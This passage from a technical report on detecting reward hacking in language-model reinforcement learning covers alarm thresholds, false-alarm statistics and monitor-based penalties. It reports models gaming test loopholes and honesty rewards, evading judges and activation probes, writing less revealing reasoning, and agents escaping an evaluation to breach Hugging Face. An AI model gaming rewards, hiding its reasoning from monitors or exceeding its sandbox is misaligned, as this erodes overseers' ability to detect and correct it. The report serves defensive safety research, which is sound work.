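One result in the study does look forward. Wang and colleagues asked whether responses that used the shortcut early in training also tended to be good answers. They defined a good answer as one with a clean score above 0.5, and computed an odds ratio from the first 60 steps:

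odds ratio = (odds of the shortcut in good answers) / (odds of the shortcut in other answers).

If 10% of good answers and 17% of the others contain self-praise, the odds ratio is about 0.54. A ratio of 1 means the shortcut is equally common in both groups. Training already favours good answers, so a shortcut that is more common in them should spread even before the policy benefits much from the bonus.

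Shortcuts with higher ratios were generally exploited sooner. The two self-praise runs had ratios of 0.53 and 0.57, and exploitation began at steps 478 and 460. In the three-part format run, the ratio was 0.86 and exploitation began at step 301. The other three runs had ratios between 0.91 and 1.09, and exploitation began between steps 68 and 116. The rank correlation between ratio and onset is −0.83, and a random ordering of six runs would produce a correlation at least this negative about 3% of the time. But the runs are not fully independent, because the two self-praise runs share the same kind of shortcut, and they account for much of the pattern.

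The paper's own follow-up experiments don't support the pattern well. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the settings with different bonuses:

| Bonus | Three-part format on VerInstruct | Favoured words on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Ratio 0.88, onset at step 316 | Ratio 0.79, onset at step 133 |
| 0.5 | Ratio 0.86, onset at step 301 | Ratio 0.91, onset at step 91 |
| 1.0 | Ratio 0.95, onset at step 262 | Ratio 0.87, onset at step 70 |

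The shortcut with the higher ratio should come first in each row, but this happens only with the original bonus of 0.5. With ratios from the first 30 steps, it doesn't happen in any row. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the relationship holds for every bonus.

The ratio also doesn't reflect how common the shortcut is. It is about 2 whether the shortcut appears in 20% of good answers and 11% of the others, or in 2% and 1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that exploitation did not emerge in two of their eight runs because the shortcuts were rare, and rarity might also explain some of the timing in the other six. Ratios for those two runs would have been a useful test, but the paper doesn't give them.

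A developer can compute this ratio only if they know the shortcut and have a clean score, so it can't help with unknown exploits. It could help rank a judge's known weaknesses, but it needs testing on many more runs.

### When written reasoning becomes less informative

A monitor that reads the policy's reasoning can catch an exploit only if the reasoning gives some sign of it. EleutherAI found that most early exploits followed reasoning that looked innocent. The reasoning becomes even less reliable if training rewards hiding the exploit. Deng and colleagues warn that this can happen when developers penalise whatever a monitor detects.

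The most recent evidence from a large commercial model comes from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3 with the release of GPT-6 Astra. It reports that Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra could sometimes avoid detection, but mostly in tests where it was told to try.

Monitoring also got harder in tests without such instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes experiments in which GPT-5.6 Sol read transcripts and answered questions about what a model had done, such as whether it had exploited its tests. When the monitor saw only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra's transcripts than on Sol's at most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning that left out useful evidence, or sometimes wrote almost none. On coding tasks designed to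 be impossible, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code restructuring, while Sol was more likely to say it was bypassing a constraint.

The monitor did better on Astra than on Sol when it saw only actions and final answers. But when it saw everything, it generally did worse on Astra, so the clearer actions didn't make up for the weaker reasoning.

These results don't show that training rewarded Astra for hiding anything. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant part of training graded the reasoning directly. Reasoning can apparently become less informative even when training doesn't grade it. Astra's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning also increased during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why.

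A reasoning monitor may therefore miss more exploits as training continues. If the number of alarms falls, the policy may be exploiting less, or its reasoning may have become less revealing. A developer can tell which by having people label a sample of recent rollouts, including some that the monitor did not flag, and measuring the monitor's recall again. Wang and colleagues' detection agent avoids this problem because it reads only the policy's final responses, but it can catch only exploits that leave a visible pattern in those responses.

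## Set the alarm and act on it

To use any of these signals on a live run, a developer has to turn it into an alarm, and most of that work comes before the run starts. The developer defines what counts as the onset of exploitation, measures the signal on reference runs, sets a threshold and decides what to do if the signal crosses it. A developer who leaves these choices until the signal starts to change can easily explain an alarm away.

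### Reference runs

The reference runs should use the same recipe as the run to be monitored. Some should contain a known loophole, and the others should be identical except for the loophole. The runs without the loophole show how high the signal climbs in ordinary training. The runs with it show whether the signal climbs before exploitation begins, and how often it fails to.

*Steering RL Training* gives an idea of what reference runs cost. The project trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode exercises with the run_tests() loophole. Before training, the model used the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of rollouts, and exploits outnumbered correct solutions after about 80 to 100 steps. A 200-step run that also recorded activations took about 3.5 hours and cost about $60, so 20 clean runs and 10 with the loophole would cost about $1,800. Nobody can repeat a frontier training run 30 times, so developers of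 frontier models have to rely on smaller reference runs, and the thresholds from those runs may not carry over.

Like the 50% rule, the point where exploits outnumber correct solutions comes too late to use for stopping a run. A live alarm should target an earlier point, such as when exploits appear in 1% of rollouts at two evaluations in a row.

Every run should log its signals by prompt as well as by step. A batch may contain only 16 problems, so if the judge wrongly flags many solutions to a few problems, the number of flags will rise whenever those problems come up. With a log for each prompt, the monitor can compare the signals for a problem with those for the same problem in the clean runs.

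### How false alarms accumulate

If each check has a false-alarm rate of α and a run has m independent checks, the chance that a clean run raises at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − α)^m.

If each of 500 independent checks has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm during the run is 99.3%. Keeping that chance to 5% requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% per check. A developer can hardly measure a rate that small, because 20 clean runs of 500 checks would contain only one false alarm on average.

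Checks in a real run are usually correlated, especially when their windows overlap. As an extreme case, suppose the 500 checks fall into 10 blocks of 50 and all the checks in a block give the same result. With a 1% false-alarm rate per check, only 9.6% of clean runs raise any alarm, but each of those runs raises about 50. Most signals fall between this case and full independence, so a threshold of 0.01% per check is usually too strict, by an unknown amount.

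A simpler method avoids the problem. The developer sets the threshold at the highest value that the signal reaches in any of a set of clean reference runs. If the next clean run resembles these runs, its maximum is equally likely to take any place when all the runs are ranked by their maxima. With n reference runs, the next run therefore has a 1 / (n + 1) probability of exceeding the threshold, however correlated the checks are. Nineteen reference runs give a false-alarm rate of 5% per run, averaged over the possible sets of reference runs. For any particular set of 19, there is a 14% chance that the true rate is above 10%.

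If a signal rises even in healthy training, as the KL divergence from the starting model does, the developer should subtract the clean runs' average at the same training step before setting the threshold. Otherwise, the threshold will reflect only how high the signal gets by the end of training.

### Waiting for more evidence

Waiting until two checks in a row exceed the threshold can reduce false alarms. If checks are independent and each has a 1% chance of exceeding it in a clean run, only about 5% of clean 500-check runs have two in a row. In the example with blocks of identical checks, the rule barely helps, because one false alarm is nearly always followed by another.

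A cumulative sum instead adds up small deviations that would not trigger an alarm individually. With z for how far the signal is above its clean average, in standard deviations, the monitor computes

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

at each step and raises an alarm when S passes a limit h. The allowance k makes the sum drift back to zero when nothing has changed. With k = 0.5 and h = 7.3, about 5% of clean 500-step runs raise an alarm, assuming that the checks are independent and normally distributed.

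The three rules then have the same false-alarm rate per run but very different delays. The table gives the approximate average wait after the signal jumps to a higher level and stays there:

| Size of the jump | One check above a strict threshold | Two checks in a row | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 300 steps | 130 steps | 15 steps |
| 2 standard deviations | 23 steps | 10 steps | 5 steps |
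| 4 standard deviations | 1.6 steps | 2.2 steps | 2.4 steps |

The cumulative sum detects a small, lasting change much sooner and a large one slightly later. Its advantage shrinks when exploits spread quickly. Suppose a monitor catches every exploit and wrongly flags 2% of honest rollouts, so that it flags 16 or more rollouts in a clean batch of 256 only about 0.01% of the time. In the earlier example, where the odds grow tenfold every 25 steps, an alarm at 16 flags would typically go off around step 62, when exploits make up about 3% of rollouts. A cumulative sum with a similar false-alarm rate would go off only six steps earlier, around step 56, when they make up about 1.7%.

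The cumulative sum is also sensitive to harmless changes. If the monitor's false-positive rate drifts from 2% to 3%, each batch has 2.6 extra flags, as many as an exploit at 1% would add, and the alarm goes off within about 15 steps. The developer can again use the clean runs, computing S for each and setting h to the highest value S reaches in any of them. This only allows for the kind of drift the clean runs contain.

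### How many rollouts to check

To see at least one exploit with 95% probability, when exploits make up a share p of rollouts, a monitor needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or about 3 / p.

For an exploit rate of 1%, this is about 300 rollouts. For the 0.09% rate that Qwen3-4B started with, it is about 3,300 rollouts, or 13 batches of 256. If the monitor recognises only 30% of exploits, the 1% case takes about 1,000 rollouts instead of 300.

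The formula treats rollouts as independent, so the 300 rollouts should come from 300 different prompts. If an exploit works on 1% of problems and the policy always uses it on those problems, taking 16 attempts at each of 19 problems gives about 300 rollouts but only a 17% chance of seeing the exploit.

With a 2% false-positive rate, the 300 rollouts produce about six false flags along with three exploits. Someone would have to read about nine rollouts, which is little work for catching an exploit when it appears in only 1% of rollouts.

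### What an alarm should trigger

A cheap response can have a low threshold, and an expensive one should wait for confirmation:

| Response | When to use it | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect flagged rollouts | After any alarm | Reviewers' time |
| Pause the run | If nobody can rule out exploitation within a set time | Idle hardware |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | After confirming an exploit | Lost training |
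| Repair the reward | After finding the loophole | Engineering work, and possibly a new loophole |
| Filter or penalise flagged rollouts | If the monitor stays accurate during training | The policy may learn to evade it |

Going back to an earlier checkpoint without repairing the reward only delays the exploit. In the example with tenfold growth, returning from step 50 to step 25 lowers the exploit rate from 1% to 0.1%, and 25 steps later it is back at 1%. Repairing the reward without going back leaves a policy that can quickly return to exploiting if a loophole reappears, as it did in the PRIME study. After a confirmed exploit, it is safer to repair the reward and resume from a checkpoint that predates the exploit's growth, which requires having saved one.

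The developer should also name in advance who may pause the run and who may overrule an alarm. Even a precise detector is no help if the people who receive its alarm don't know what it means.

### Filtering and penalising flagged rollouts

The last response in the table changes the monitor's role, since a signal used as a training target can stop measuring what it did. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* tests how quickly this happens. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B in three environments, with ten runs per setting:

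| Environment | What earns reward | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 points for passing the tests, 0.5 for compiling | Replacing run_tests() |
| Medical chat | 1 point for agreeing with the physician, 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who is wrong | Agreeing with the patient |
| Biographies | Detail, accuracy and quality | Inventing facts to add detail |

The study compared two realistic monitors. One was a probe, a small classifier trained on data from outside the environment to read the policy's activations. The other was a language-model judge, Qwen3 235B, given a general description of reward hacking that did not mention the loophole. Both had thresholds meant to flag 5% of honest responses. Flagged rollouts either lost points (the penalty) or were dropped from the update (screening).

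In the coding environment, most runs with a penalty from either monitor still ended in exploitation. Simulated monitors, which used the true labels with 10% or 30% of them flipped at random, did at least as well as the real ones. A policy can learn which exploits a real monitor misses, but it can't do this when the mistakes are random.

The rewards show how good a monitor has to be. A successful exploit earns 3.5 points, and the standard penalty is 3. If the monitor catches a share r of exploits and wrongly flags a share f of honest attempts, and a share s of honest attempts succeed, an exploit earns 3.5 − 3r on average and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − 3f. The exploit therefore pays less only if

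r − f > 1 − s.

The policy was solving about 35% of problems when exploitation usually began. With 90% accuracy on both kinds of response, an honest attempt scored higher than an exploit (1.25 points versus 0.8). To get the same result, a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts would have to catch more than 70% of exploits, and keep doing so as the policy adapts.

The inequality also suggests that easier problems should help because they raise s, and the experiments supported this. Without a monitor, all runs on the hardest problems ended in exploitation, compared with 60% on the easiest set. Exploitation also began about 70 steps later on the easiest set.

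The policies evaded the judge with simple tricks, such as adding an explanation after the code, which they did in 5% of exploits in unmonitored runs but 29% in runs with a judge. They evaded the probe at first by using exploits that it already missed. Later, their activations also shifted so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. A developer can detect this shift by running the frozen starting model over the policy's responses and comparing the probe's scores on the two models' activations. In these runs, however, the shift appeared only after exploitation had become dominant.

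Screening with the probe prevented the shift in activations, but policies still exploited the cases it missed. Screening with the judge did not help. *Steering RL Training*, an earlier project on the same coding task, found that even perfect screening left exploits in 0.9% of responses, because the policy kept trying to overwrite the tests on problems it solved correctly. Screening also shrinks the batch, so any exploit it misses has more influence on the update.

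That earlier project got much better results from a probe penalty, with no exploitation in three runs. It had trained its probe on examples of the exploit, which probably explains most of the difference. In the later study, a probe trained on exploits from three earlier runs also suppressed exploitation, both in repeats of those runs and in new ones, although the policies in the new runs still learned to shift their activations. Reference runs can therefore also provide examples for training a probe.

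Making the penalty stronger did not reliably fix the problem. When the penalty had double the weight and was proportional to the probe's or judge's score, 40% of runs degenerated into giving only wrong answers.

The researchers then combined easier problems and lower thresholds with a stronger judge or, for the probe, with screening. In medical chat, this cut the exploit rate by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of runs without the loophole, and lowered performance by at most 1.2 points. For biographies, the judge cut the exploit rate by 86 points, but the probe cut it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of exploits in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during the run.

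These experiments measure prevention rather than warning, but they show that a developer who uses a monitor to change the reward needs a different signal for the alarm.

### Combining signals

A second judge may be an unreliable alarm. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that Qwen3 235B's accuracy as a judge fell by 43% in three runs that trained against it. Most of the tricks that worked on Qwen3 also worked on three other judges from different developers, whose accuracy fell by 30 to 34% on the same responses even though the policy had never trained against them.

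Related errors also weaken the usual argument for requiring two alarms at once. If each signal has a false-alarm rate of α and the correlation between their false alarms is ρ, both go off together at a rate of

α² + ρα(1 − α).

If each signal has a false alarm rate α of 1% per check, an alarm that requires both signals goes off falsely in 0.01% of checks when the signals are independent, but in about 0.5% when the correlation ρ between their false alarms is 0.5. An alarm that requires only one of the signals catches more exploits, but it goes off falsely in almost 2% of checks if the signals are independent.

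Signals from different kinds of evidence are less likely to fail together. A policy that writes persuasive comments can fool several judges, but the comments don't change how many programs fail a hidden set of tests or how many rollouts define their own run_tests(). The developer can treat the combination as one signal and take its threshold from the clean runs, as with any other signal, without estimating ρ.

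### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model in February 2026 after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had never mentioned one, and adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before this behaviour, changed the training environments and resumed training.

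This was early detection rather than a forecast. The checkpoint predates the behaviour, so the warning seems to have come within about three days of the behaviour's start. Anthropic doesn't say how common the behaviour had become, so if onset means reaching a certain share of rollouts, we can't tell whether the warning came before or after it.

Anthropic detected reward hacking in Claude Sonnet 3.7 only late in training. It then expanded its monitoring from a few classifiers to an automated review of every environment before and during training. By spring 2026, problems were arriving faster than people could review the flags. In April, the company froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use, for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Reviewers had also dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments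 in training longer. A developer should therefore re-examine a sample of dismissed alarms before concluding that a detector is imprecise.

OpenAI tightened its procedures after an incident in July 2026, when its agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new monitoring, which now covers all reinforcement learning with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers check the model's activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which are slower and use more compute. The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish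 within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Such a rule can make sense even with many false alarms. Anthropic lost three days of training. If a 30-minute pause would avoid a loss of that size, pausing at every alarm saves at least as much time as it takes, as long as at least one alarm in 144 is correct.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks because of the incident and an upcoming model's cybersecurity abilities, not because a monitor had flagged exploitation in those runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article about these guidelines, that a run should stop automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and that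 each senior reviewer can veto a run. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, and said that OpenAI also measures during training how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour.

The Hugging Face incident shows that an alarm achieves little without an agreed response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant the communication between the agents was, and the evaluations resumed. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that a monitoring alert on 27 June did not stop the work either.

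OpenAI found the closest thing to a missed warning during training only afterwards, when it reviewed the model's old reasoning for its technical report on the incident. Cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had increased over the training runs behind the model. The trend was in the logs, but nobody had been tracking it. OpenAI now plans to use severity thresholds to decide whether to contain a problem at once, correct it during training or fix it before the next run.

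OpenAI also claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, so the incident is not an independent test. The breach also happened during an evaluation, long after the behaviour had begun to spread in training.

None of these accounts documents an alarm that came before proxy exploitation began in a training run. The research doesn't either, because the PRIME score's lead time was measured on finished runs and *SimHack* makes its forecasts before a run starts. No published study of reward hacking appears to have set an alarm using one set of runs and then tested it, step by step, on new ones.
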